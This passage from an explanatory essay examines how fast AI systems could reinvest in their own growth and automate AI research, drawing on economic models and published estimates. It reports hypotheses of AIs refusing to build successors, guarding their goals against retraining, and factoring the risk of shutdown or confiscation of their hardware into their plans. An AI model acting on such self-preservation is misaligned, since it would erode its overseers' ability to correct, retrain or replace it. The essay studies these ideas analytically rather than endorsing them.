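His own evidence is an informal test of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and explained why. The model could evidently identify the right answer, but this was a conversation with one model that had no money to spend and nothing to gain, so it tells us little about how a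 model would behave with its own budget.

Neither test measures a reinvestment share. A better test would give a model an income and a goal, let it buy more capacity, and leave out any suggestion that it should grow. Varying the deadline would help show why the model reinvests. A model that reinvests because growth serves its goal should stop about one payback time before the deadline, whereas a model that has just learned to accumulate would keep buying.

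### Refusing to build a stronger successor

Salib, a law professor, accepts the standard reasons for fearing powerful AI and argues that they also give an AI reason to fear building a more capable successor. People worry about building a system more capable than they are because they can't guarantee that it will share their goals. An AI would have the same worry about its successor. If the successor had different goals, it could take the original's resources or destroy it.

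Salib argues that an AI would gain little by giving its successor the same training objective that people gave it, because a system can learn a goal that only resembles its objective. Suppose that training rewarded an AI for making paper clips, and it came to value bending metal. It trains a more capable successor with the same rewards, but the successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor is an improvement by the original objective, but to the first AI it is a rival that uses up metal without bending it. The first AI can't simply copy its real goal into the successor, because that goal is spread over billions of numerical parameters that nobody, including the AI, yet knows how to interpret.

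The danger depends on how the AI expands. Training a new model and retraining itself carry the most risk, because learning can change goals in both cases. Some readers objected that an AI that modifies itself is still the same AI. Salib replied on the AI Alignment Forum that the modified system might have new goals and would then want to keep them, so it wouldn't change itself back.

Exact copies avoid this problem because they involve no new training, but they can still become competitors. If an AI wants to bend as much metal as possible itself, its copy will want to do the same, and the two will compete for metal. Salib thinks such self-centred goals are likely, because training usually rewards a system for what it does and not for what happens elsewhere. Even copies that share a goal might behave badly in large numbers, much as a corporation can do things that few of its employees want.

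Salib thinks faster hardware is the least risky improvement for an AI, since it leaves the AI's parameters alone. He still sees some risk, because a mind running at enormous speed might develop new priorities. Building a chip factory would also give people time to notice and intervene. Buying chips is less conspicuous, but an AI that uses them to run more copies of itself also takes on the risks of copying. Some software work is similarly safe, such as writing code that runs the same model on fewer chips, because it doesn't alter what the model has learned.

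A cautious AI might therefore reinvest just as much but spend it differently, putting more into chips and efficient code and less into new models. That would probably slow growth even if s stayed the same, because hardware takes longer to expand and the AI would give up some of the growth from better software.

Salib predicts that progress will level off once AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if the AIs can influence it. Most people can understand why a more capable AI might be dangerous, very few can improve on the best existing AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He expects AIs to acquire these abilities in the same order, so they would recognise the danger before they could build a successor and would refuse to build one until they could control its goals.

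So far, though, AI companies decide whether to build successors, and Anthropic already uses Claude in that work. Salib's argument doesn't apply to a model that has no goals of its own to protect, and he warns that people might use such models to improve AI. Even an AI with such goals might prefer to help build its successor if it expected to be replaced regardless, to try to influence the successor's goals.

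The argument also assumes that an AI will try to keep its present goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute this in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They argue that rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, and that an agent which gives up a goal no longer has it, so changing its goals needn't be irrational. This removes one reason to expect every rational AI to refuse to change its goals. A particular AI may still care what its successor does. For example, an AI that cares how many paper clips there will be in the future has a reason to care whether its successor will make them.

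### How much a patient AI would save

Suppose an AI has found a way to expand that it considers safe. It must then decide how much to spend on its goal now and how much to invest so that it can spend more later. Economists call spending on the goal consumption, and their simplest growth model gives an exact split between consumption and investment.

How much an AI would reinvest depends on two of its preferences. The first is impatience, ρ, the rate at which it discounts the future. At ρ = 2% a year, a benefit next year counts for about 2% less than the same benefit now. The second is its dislike of uneven consumption over time, θ. When consumption doubles, the value of a little extra consumption falls to half if θ is 1, to a quarter if θ is 2 and to a sixteenth if θ is 4. An AI with a high θ is therefore reluctant to give up consumption now in order to have much more later.

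Ignoring wear, capacity earns a return of 1/P a year. If consumption is growing at a rate g, an extra unit of it loses value at the rate θg, because the AI will already be consuming more. It loses a further ρ a year through impatience. The AI should invest until the return from waiting just matches these losses:

1/P = ρ + θg

In steady growth, consumption and capacity grow at the same rate. From the growth identity, that rate is s/P. Substituting it for g gives the best share to reinvest:

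s = (1 − ρP)/θ

With a payback time of one year and impatience of 2%, the AI reinvests 98% of its output if θ is 1, 49% if θ is 2 and 24.5% if θ is 4. The table also shows the shares for longer and shorter payback times, with the tripling times in brackets.

| Dislike of uneven consumption (θ) | P = 10 years | P = 1 year | P = 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% (14 years) | 98% (1.1 years) | 99.96% (7.7 days) |
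| 2 | 40% (27 years) | 49% (2.2 years) | 49.98% (15 days) |
| 4 | 20% (55 years) | 24.5% (4.5 years) | 24.99% (31 days) |

As the payback time becomes very short, s approaches 1/θ, so the share still depends on θ even when returns are very high. Higher returns make each unit of investment more rewarding, but they also make the AI much richer in the future, which gives it less reason to give up consumption now. For θ = 2, cutting the payback time from ten years to a week raises the share only from 40% to about 50%.

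An AI that reinvests only a quarter of its output can still grow rapidly. With a one-week payback period, it triples its capacity in a month.

Fear of losing everything has the same effect as impatience. If the AI sees a 50% chance each year that people will shut it down or confiscate its hardware, ρ rises by about 69 percentage points. With a one-year payback and θ = 1, the share it reinvests falls from 98% to 29%. With a one-week payback, the share stays near 99% because the AI recovers its investment long before it expects to be shut down or lose its hardware.

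If θ is well below 1, the formula can give a share above 100%. At θ = 0.5 and a one-year payback it gives 196%, so the model has no best plan, because the AI always gains by waiting longer. The AI that wants digits of pi is an extreme case, because it values each digit as much as the last (θ = 0). With a ten-year deadline it had a sensible plan, but without one it would buy chips forever and never calculate anything.

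A pure accumulator, an AI that values capacity for its own sake, reinvests all its output whatever the values of ρ and θ. This consumption model doesn't apply to it because it has no consumption to spread over time.

We can't yet say which of these cases a real AI would resemble. Economists estimate θ for people from how they save and deal with risk. To estimate it for an AI, we would have to watch the AI make similar choices with money it could keep, and its θ might change with the next round of training.

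### Selection among rivals

Heavy reinvestment could come to dominate even if most AIs didn't favour it. Suppose two AIs each have a one-year payback. One reinvests 98% of its output and the other 49%, and the heavy reinvestor starts with 1% of their combined capacity. If neither changes its rate, the heavy reinvestor has half of the total after about nine years and 99% after about nineteen. With a one-week payback, it reaches half in about nine weeks.

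The economist Robin Hanson applied this reasoning to the settlement of space. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), he imagines colonists who spread from star to star, building up resources at each stop and then launching "seeds" towards the next. Colonists who linger fall behind, so the frontier is eventually occupied by those whose habits carry them outwards fastest. In another essay, *The Great Filter*, he concludes more generally that competition should push colonists towards the highest feasible rate of economic growth.

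Those who reinvest heavily don't always become more numerous. At the very front of Hanson's wave, on average only one of the seeds launched from each stop survives to found a new colony, so the colonists' numbers there hardly grow even though they put enormous resources into speed.

The argument holds only if rivals reinvest different amounts and are free to do so. Hanson (2003) writes that nothing "short of a unified control over the universe" replaces evolution in the long run. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. A government that taxed reinvestment, or a single AI that controlled all the others, could stop the selection.

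Competition also needs time to have an effect. *Space races* models colonists as traveling so far at each step that there are only a few generations, which gives competition less chance to change how they behave. Among AIs on Earth, time would matter more than the number of generations, since an AI can keep reinvesting without producing a successor.

An AI that reinvests heavily needs secure rights to what it already holds, because it gains nothing if others can take what it builds. But Hanson assumes that nobody enforces ownership of unclaimed stars and that the first to arrive keeps what it finds, which makes speed more valuable. If others already owned all the land and minerals that AIs needed, a fast-growing AI would have to buy them, and some of its gains would go to slower-growing owners.

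Selection acts on behaviour, so the winner needn't value growth itself. An AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi could reinvest for centuries as heavily as one that values only growth, and start calculating only when the competition ended. So even if we knew that heavy reinvestors had won, we would know little about what they would eventually do with their capacity.

While people own AI systems, they can also interrupt the process. In the example with a one-year payback, the heavy reinvestor has about a tenth of total capacity after five years. If its owner then cut the share of output it reinvests to 49%, it would stay at a tenth. With a one-week payback, the owner would have to make that cut within about five weeks to hold it at a tenth.

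## How automated research multiplies AI on the same chips

Better software runs on the chips an AI factory already has, and developing it takes mainly AI labour and some computing time. Software research is therefore the form of reinvestment most likely to recover its inputs within days.

When automated researchers find a way to do the same work with less computation, the same chips can run more researchers, or more capable ones, which then look for further savings. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this loop with a toy model in which all progress consists of research papers. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers.

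Suppose an AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers make the software efficient enough to run two researchers on the same chips. That first doubling takes two months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the next one needs three papers, which the two researchers write in a month and a half. The doublings keep getting faster, and mathematically the number of researchers reaches infinity eight months after the start. If each doubling instead needs three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and growth keeps slowing.

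### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones published the standard equation for this kind of process in 1995, to describe how research raises productivity. For AI software it reads

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. R is the amount of research under way, and δ sets the overall pace.

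The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.6, they make only 52% more, because some of them try the same ideas or wait for each other's results. AI researchers might duplicate less work than people do, since copies can share what they know directly.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, δ · R^λ · A^(−β). If β is 0.5 and the workforce stays constant, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 29%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of easy gains that researchers can make only once, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

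While people do the research, R depends on how many of them companies hire. Under full automation, R is AI labour, which equals computing power C times efficiency A. Substituting C · A for R gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

On a fixed stock of chips, C is constant, so A increases at a speed proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Each gain in efficiency enlarges the workforce, which raises the growth rate through λ, but it also uses up an idea, which lowers the growth rate through β. The growth rate rises over time if λ is larger than β.

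The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r, so r has to be above 1. When research effort grows at a steady rate, the equation implies that efficiency grows λ/β times as fast. Economists can therefore estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, using years in which people did all the research.

The ratio r determines whether growth accelerates, but the difference λ − β determines how sharply. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 7%. With λ = 0.12 and β = 0.1, r is still 1.2, but each doubling raises the growth rate by only 1.4%. So we can't work out from r alone how long it would take to go from tripling every month to tripling every week.

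### How many AI researchers the chips could run

Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so once training ends, a company can use the same chips to run many copies. In 2025, Eth and Davidson estimated that these chips could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and that the number would reach many millions within a few years.

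The number of copies that can run rises as models grow. Under the usual method for training language models, a hundred times as much compute trains a model ten times as large on ten times as much data. Each copy takes only ten times as much compute to run, so a hundred times as many chips can run ten times as many copies.

By comparison, perhaps a few hundred thousand people in the world do research on AI software, and most of them don't work on the leading models. That estimate is an extrapolation from attendance at 14 large AI conferences, which totalled 63,000 in 2023.

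Each copy may do less work than one human researcher, though. The first AI able to do all the work might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect falling costs to close that gap within months or a few years. They roughly guess that automation would shorten the time efficiency takes to double from about six months to one or two. At that pace, efficiency would triple every seven to fourteen weeks.

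What happens next depends on r. Suppose the first doubling takes a month and researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1). If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r is 3, those doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Software improves 32-fold in about ten and a half weeks, and by then it is tripling more than once a week.

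In another of their examples, r is only 0.9, but software at first doubles in three days and triples in about five. Within three weeks, a tripling takes more than seven days. The first year still brings about 30 doublings, which by their count would be about five years of progress at today's rate.

### Estimates of the return to research

The best-studied case is computer vision, where Epoch AI measured how much less computation it took each year to train a program to recognise images equally well. It measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning. Efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of effort. The table also includes Epoch AI's estimates for other fields, collected by Eth and Davidson, and Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, cited by Tadepalli.

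| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | not given |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | not given |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |

The logic solvers, linear programming and chess programs in this sample mostly don't use deep learning, so the language-model and computer-vision rows matter most. Both have central estimates above 1. But a count of authors or employees is a crude measure of research effort. If the average researcher became less productive as newcomers joined the field, effort grew more slowly than the headcount, and the true r is higher.

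These estimates cover only the efficiency of training. Eth and Davidson think r could be up to twice as high if it also counted improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, and perhaps twice as high again if it counted new capabilities. Their best guess for r is therefore about 1 to 4.

Eth and Davidson then reduce their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2, because the computing power available for experiments grew every year in the past but wouldn't grow in a software loop. If added computing power produced much of the progress attributed to researchers in the estimates, r on a fixed stock of chips is lower than the historical figures. Eth and Davidson, who say they hesitated to publish a number at all, put the probability of accelerating software growth at 30% to 60%, assuming full automation, fixed hardware and nobody stepping in to slow it down.

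Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, make the adjustments one at a time:

- They start from the 1.4 for computer vision and double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also yields more capable models.
- Improvements after the main training run raise it to 4.
- The lack of growth in computing power for experiments lowers it to 3.
- Past researchers could pick off easy ideas each time larger machines arrived, which a factory with fixed hardware can't do. This lowers it to 1.7.
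- By about 2030, researchers will have used up more of the easy ideas, which brings it to 1.2.

Around this median they assume a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives roughly a 60% chance that r is above 1. The result depends heavily on individual steps. The doubling for capability is based partly on toy machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of 1.7, and partly on studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. If the factor were 1 instead of 2, the estimate of r would be 0.6 and growth would slow from the start. An appendix estimates r without capability gains at 1 to 2, but leaves out the reductions for fixed hardware.

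### Forethought's estimates of speed and size

Davidson and Houlden used their range for r to simulate what happens after full automation. They define full automation as AI that could replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast.

To estimate how much this would speed up software progress at first, Davidson and Houlden asked AI researchers, whose answers implied a speed-up of 10, 21 or 28 times, depending on the wording of the question. A simple economic model gave 15, far below the 900-fold increase in thinking. In that model, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress only 2.8 times, because they duplicate work and share the same computing power for experiments. Making each one think 30 times as fast multiplies the speed by a further 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median estimate of 8, with a range from 2 to 32,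 because earlier and weaker AI would already have made some of the easy improvements.

The simulation also includes a limit on how good software can get. r is assumed to fall by the same amount with each doubling of software and to reach zero at the limit. The model was run many times, each time with inputs drawn at random from their ranges.

The table shows how often AI made at least a given amount of progress within a given time. A year of progress means a tenfold rise in effective compute, about the recent yearly gain from more computing power and better software combined. The last column converts each result into an average tripling time.

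| Result | Share of runs | Average tripling time of effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress within a year | about 60% | 58 days or less |
| 3 years within four months | about 40% | 19 days or less |
| 10 years within a year | about 20% | 17 days or less |
| 10 years within four months | about 10% | 6 days or less |

These triplings are faster than those calculated earlier from 80,000 Hours' account of Davidson's forecast, which treated a year of progress as a threefold gain in software. On the new measure, about one run in ten averages more than one tripling a week for four months.

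However, growth in effective compute makes each AI more capable as well as increasing the number of AIs. Davidson and Houlden use a conversion by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which a millionfold rise in effective compute gives a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. The amount of thinking done therefore triples less than eight times while effective compute triples nearly thirteen times. On this conversion, a factory could triple its effective compute weekly while the amount of thinking it does triples about every twelve days.

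The initial speed matters more than the acceleration in most of these runs. When r starts at its median of 1.2, it falls below 1 once software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limit, and growth slows from then on. A factory that starts twice as fast goes through its whole explosion in half the time.

In the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating coding to vastly outperforming every human AI researcher in eight months. Davidson and Houlden equate this with six years of progress and see about a 20% chance of something faster than the scenario's median forecast. Erdil and Barnett, whom they cite as sceptics, doubt that a software explosion would last beyond one tenfold gain in algorithms.

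Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and ask readers not to put much faith in the exact numbers. The model extends past trends smoothly, so it leaves out the possibility of a radically better method or a sudden dead end. It also assumes that full automation arrives all at once. In a variant where automation builds up over five years, the share of runs with ten years of progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%. Davidson and Houlden think this is probably because the variant also starts with a higher r and more room for improvement.

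### Cheaper AI and smarter AI

In the research equation, enough ordinary researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects that this would mean some number of first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates gains in efficiency (how much work AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform) from gains in capability (the share of research tasks it can perform).

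If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks almost for free, but research still waits for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can take on more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them, and the number of AI workers doesn't grow. Growth on fixed chips therefore accelerates only if both returns are above 1:

- efficiency return = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort
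- capability return = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research effort)

Here σ (sigma) measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. The closer σ is to 1, the less the remaining human tasks slow the research.

Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency progress into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Comparing the two rates gives a return of 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52.

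For capability, he uses measurements from METR, an evaluation group, of the longest tasks AI can complete half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it. The length AI can handle has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of the growth to software. He then estimates how research time divides between short and long tasks, and concludes that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He estimates the capability return at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

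In 56% of 200,000 random draws, the efficiency return exceeds 1. The capability return does so in 85%, and both do in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the input ranges he chose. He is more certain that efficiency is the bottleneck, because it has the lower return in 80% of draws.

This makes the higher estimates of r harder to accept. Eth and Davidson raised r substantially because software progress also makes AI more capable, and so did Davidson and Houlden. Tadepalli counts better work on an existing task as efficiency. In his account, a newly possible task adds no AI workers, so learning new tasks can't make up for an efficiency return below 1. At his central estimates, cutting the efficiency return by 6% would prevent acceleration, however quickly AI learned new tasks.

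His capability figure rests on little data, because he estimated the spread of long research tasks from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. The efficiency figure compares prices from 2024 and 2025 with staff growth since late 2022, so the periods don't match. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments. It always keeps some tasks for people, so it describes the approach to full automation better than what comes afterwards. In the model, an AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task.

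### The speed-up that weekly tripling needs

Software progress now multiplies AI efficiency roughly 3-fold to 10-fold a year, depending on how it is measured. If efficiency triples once a year, progress would have to speed up about 52-fold for it to triple every week. At 10-fold a year, efficiency already triples about 2.1 times a year, so the required speed-up is about 25-fold. The table applies the same calculation to published rates.

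| What the rate measures | Growth per year | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training gains that don't depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | over 600 |
| Training computation for image recognition | 2.5-fold | 62 |
| Training computation for language models | 2.7-fold | 58 |
| Price of running open models, without hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 49 |
| Price of running language models, all causes | 10-fold | 25 |
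| Software, counting gains in capability | 16-fold | 21 |

The 10-fold rate comes from an informal analysis that Eth and Davidson cite. It tracks what customers pay for a given level of performance, which also falls when hardware gets cheaper or sellers accept lower margins, so the rate overstates software progress. Eth and Davidson compromise on a doubling every six months, or 4-fold a year, which would need to speed up 41 times. The price of a given level of performance on particular tests has fallen much faster, by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year in figures that Tadepalli cites, partly because companies spent more on training so that each model costs less to run.

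The bottom row uses Davidson and Houlden's assumption that software doubles every three months once they count greater capability as extra AI workers. On that measure, the 21-fold speed-up is within their range of 2 to 32 for the start of full automation, and about one in six of their draws is above 21. The 52-fold speed-up is above the range. Whether weekly tripling could begin immediately therefore depends partly on whether we count greater capability as extra workers.

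The top row matters for an operation that can't add chips. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Tadepalli uses, retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. An operation with fixed hardware would keep the benefits of its present scale, but it couldn't gain more by training on ever more chips. If future gains depend on growth in scale to the same extent, we can infer little from the historical rates about what AI researchers could achieve on the same chips.

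The fastest rate Eth and Davidson report is for programs that learned to play the video game Dota, whose training efficiency doubled every 25 days. That is equivalent to tripling about every 40 days, nearly six times slower than tripling weekly. The estimate comes from a rough analysis over a short period.

### From a month to a week

Suppose full automation begins with efficiency tripling once a month. This is already 12 times as fast as progress of 3-fold a year. A month is about 4.35 weeks, so the growth rate has to rise 4.35-fold before a tripling takes a week. Since the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), efficiency has to rise by a factor of

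4.35^(1/(λ−β))

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 10 and efficiency has to rise about 2.4 million-fold. Lowering β to 0.3 reduces the exponent to 3.33 and the required rise to about 134-fold. If nothing else interferes, the equation gives about seven months for the larger rise and ten weeks for the smaller one. Waiting for experiments and training runs would lengthen both times.

The two cases correspond to r = 1.2 and r = 2, both well within the published ranges. At Tadepalli's efficiency return of 1.07, with λ still at 0.6, efficiency would have to rise by a factor of about 10^16. Growth would accelerate in all three cases, but in the last it would do so too slowly to make much practical difference.

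The 134-fold gain has some precedent. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate that the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2 rose about a hundredfold in three years, though computing power was growing at the time. A 2.4-million-fold gain is about 350 times the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues accounted for over 11 years.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI research is fully automated. They assume that training the first AI that can do this research takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up and learning a profession. Matching the brain's efficiency would give about four orders of magnitude, with a range of two to six. They add four to ten more because an AI could learn in better ways than a person does. People, for instance, see little data for the size of their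 brains and spend much of their time on things unrelated to AI research.

The figures for possible improvements beyond the brain come largely from guesses. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, an author said he had interviewed various people about how large each improvement might be. He agreed that it would be fair to use a much wider range, which would put more probability on the most dramatic outcomes.

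If the room for improvement is anywhere near as large as they estimate, a 134-fold gain (about two orders of magnitude) fits easily, and even a 2.4 million-fold gain (just over six) fits within most of the range. But the calculation held r constant. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, r falls steadily towards zero as software approaches its limit, which changes the result.

Suppose there are 11 orders of magnitude of room for efficiency to improve, the middle of their range, and λ stays at 0.6. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 before efficiency has risen a hundredfold. The tripling time shortens from a month to about 24 days, then lengthens again. If r starts at 2, the factory reaches weekly triplings, but after a gain of about 280-fold instead of 134-fold. If r starts at 2 with only six orders of magnitude of room, the fastest tripling takes about eight and a half days.

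## How experiments and training time slow automated research

An AI researcher that thinks of a better training method still has to test it, usually by training a model with it, which takes both chips and time. In most of the calculations so far, extra thinking turns directly into better software. In practice, ten times as many researchers would share the same chips for their experiments, and extra thinking would not make a three-month training run finish sooner.

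### More researchers on the same chips

The shortage of chips matters less if thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs used when the ratio of their prices changes by 1%.

If an AI could work out the result of any experiment by reasoning alone, extra researchers could completely replace computing power, and σ would be infinite.

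If instead every idea needed a test run and nobody could guess which ideas would work, extra researchers would only lengthen the queue for chips, and σ would be zero.

For the cases in between, the usual formula combines experimental computing power, E, and research labour, L, into a single measure of research effort:

research effort = [γ · E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on computing power. At σ = 1 the formula becomes E^γ · L^(1−γ). In the table, both inputs and research effort start at 1, the inputs have equal weight, and only labour increases.

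| σ | Effort with 2× labour | Effort with 100× labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 35 | no limit |

If σ is below 1, adding labour can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through an example with σ at about 0.83, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI speeds up software progress only about 30-fold. Tripling every week requires a speed-up of between 21-fold and 52-fold on most measures of today's progress, so this ceiling is high enough on some of those measures but not on others.

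The ceiling also depends on the weight γ. If companies choose their inputs to keep costs down, γ equals computing power's share of research spending at the start. In one estimate from the survey by Cunningham and colleagues, researchers' pay is around a third of the cost of training models. If that gave computing power a weight of two thirds, the 32-fold ceiling would fall to about 8-fold. With a weight of one third, it would rise to 243-fold. The weight depends on what a company already has. For example, a second researcher would help a great deal in a lab with thousands of chips and only one researcher.

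### Estimates from what companies bought

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from how AI companies responded to prices. Over the past decade, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Companies should have shifted heavily towards chips if chips can easily replace researchers, and kept roughly the same mix if they can't.

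Whitfill and Wu's data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. They took staff numbers from the data company PitchBook, and pay from financial statements where these existed and otherwise from job adverts, salary websites and news reports. They based the price of computing power on rental rates for the chips each company was probably using at the time. They measured how computing power per employee changed as pay rose relative to the price of computing.

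In their baseline version, a 1% rise in pay relative to the price of computing goes with 2.58% more research computing per employee. With a σ of 2.58, computing and employees are easy to substitute for each other, so there is no ceiling. As before, whether growth accelerates depends on whether the return to research, r, is above 1.

Their second version assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs, so it counts how many experiments of that size the company can afford. Those training runs grew so much that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, even though each unit of computing became cheaper. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing, so they probably can't do without it. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but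 this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The conditions for acceleration differ between the two versions. If σ is exactly 1 and the inputs have equal weight, r must exceed 2 for growth to accelerate. If σ is below 1, growth on fixed chips can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers alone would already produce accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

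The baseline relies on better data, but there is also an argument for the other version. Taking the size of training runs into account changed the result drastically, which shouldn't have happened if raw computing power were the right measure.

The weakest data in both versions are for research computing, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't observe. They assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that only a tenth of OpenAI's research computing went on final training runs, which suggests that a third is far too low. Using the wrong constant ratio wouldn't affect the estimate of σ, because it shifts every observation equally, but a change in the true ratio over time would. This would affect the second version most, because a constant ratio there means that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never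 changed.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in five other ways, such as using only DeepMind's data or leaving out 2024. The baseline model gave values of σ between 0.89 and 2.77, and the second version of the model gave values between −0.77 and 0.13. The baseline's low of 0.89, which is below 1, came from calculating the price of computing differently. Even at that value, with equal weights, the ceiling on the speed-up is above 300-fold, which is high enough for a factory to triple weekly. At a σ near zero, the factory would gain almost nothing from extra researchers. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

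### Cheaper and smaller experiments

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute that experiments need. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many tests of models at a given level of capability. Both inputs to research then double, so neither limits the other, and growth accelerates whenever r is above 1.

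The reply works if tests on models of a given capability stay informative. They don't in Whitfill and Wu's second version, where a useful test needs nearly as much raw computing power as the largest training run, so better algorithms don't change the number of useful tests.

Researchers can also run smaller experiments and extrapolate. If results from a run with a thousandth of the computing power carry over to full size, a company can run 1,000 experiments with the computing power of one full-size run. This makes research faster, but Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage doesn't change σ or the conditions for acceleration. The AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones to get past the ceiling.

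Another reply is based on past progress. Davidson notes that growth in computing power hasn't let companies run more near-frontier experiments, because the computing power each one needs grew just as fast. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year over the same period. If thinking couldn't replace large experiments at all, research effort would have stayed flat and progress would have slowed as the easy ideas ran out. Instead, efficiency kept growing about threefold a year, so either thinking did replace some large experiments, or growth in computing power made new ideas available.

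An experiment could distinguish between these explanations better than more historical data could. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental computing power, then compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest using AI labour instead of human labour. Companies could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both, which would be cheaper still.

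Doubling the labour would reveal little, though. In the table above, doubling it raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 47% if σ is 2.58, and ordinary variation between teams could easily hide the difference. With a hundred times the labour, effort rises twofold if σ is 0.5 and 35-fold if σ is 2.58. A company can't hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it could run that many more AI agents. The experiment should also vary the size of the model that the teams are trying to improve. If teams working on larger models need more computing power to make the same progress, Whitfill and Wu's second version is closer to the truth.

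### Algorithms that need larger training runs

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes the retraining experiments mentioned earlier. The researchers trained small language models, with at most 29 million parameters, and measured how much computing power each version needed to reach the same accuracy.

Most of the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested reduced the computing power needed by less than half. Together, the innovations made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the standard kind of neural network for language before the Transformer. Multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7, so the gains partly overlap. Including published estimates for changes they didn't test, such as better training data, brings the total to about 76-fold.

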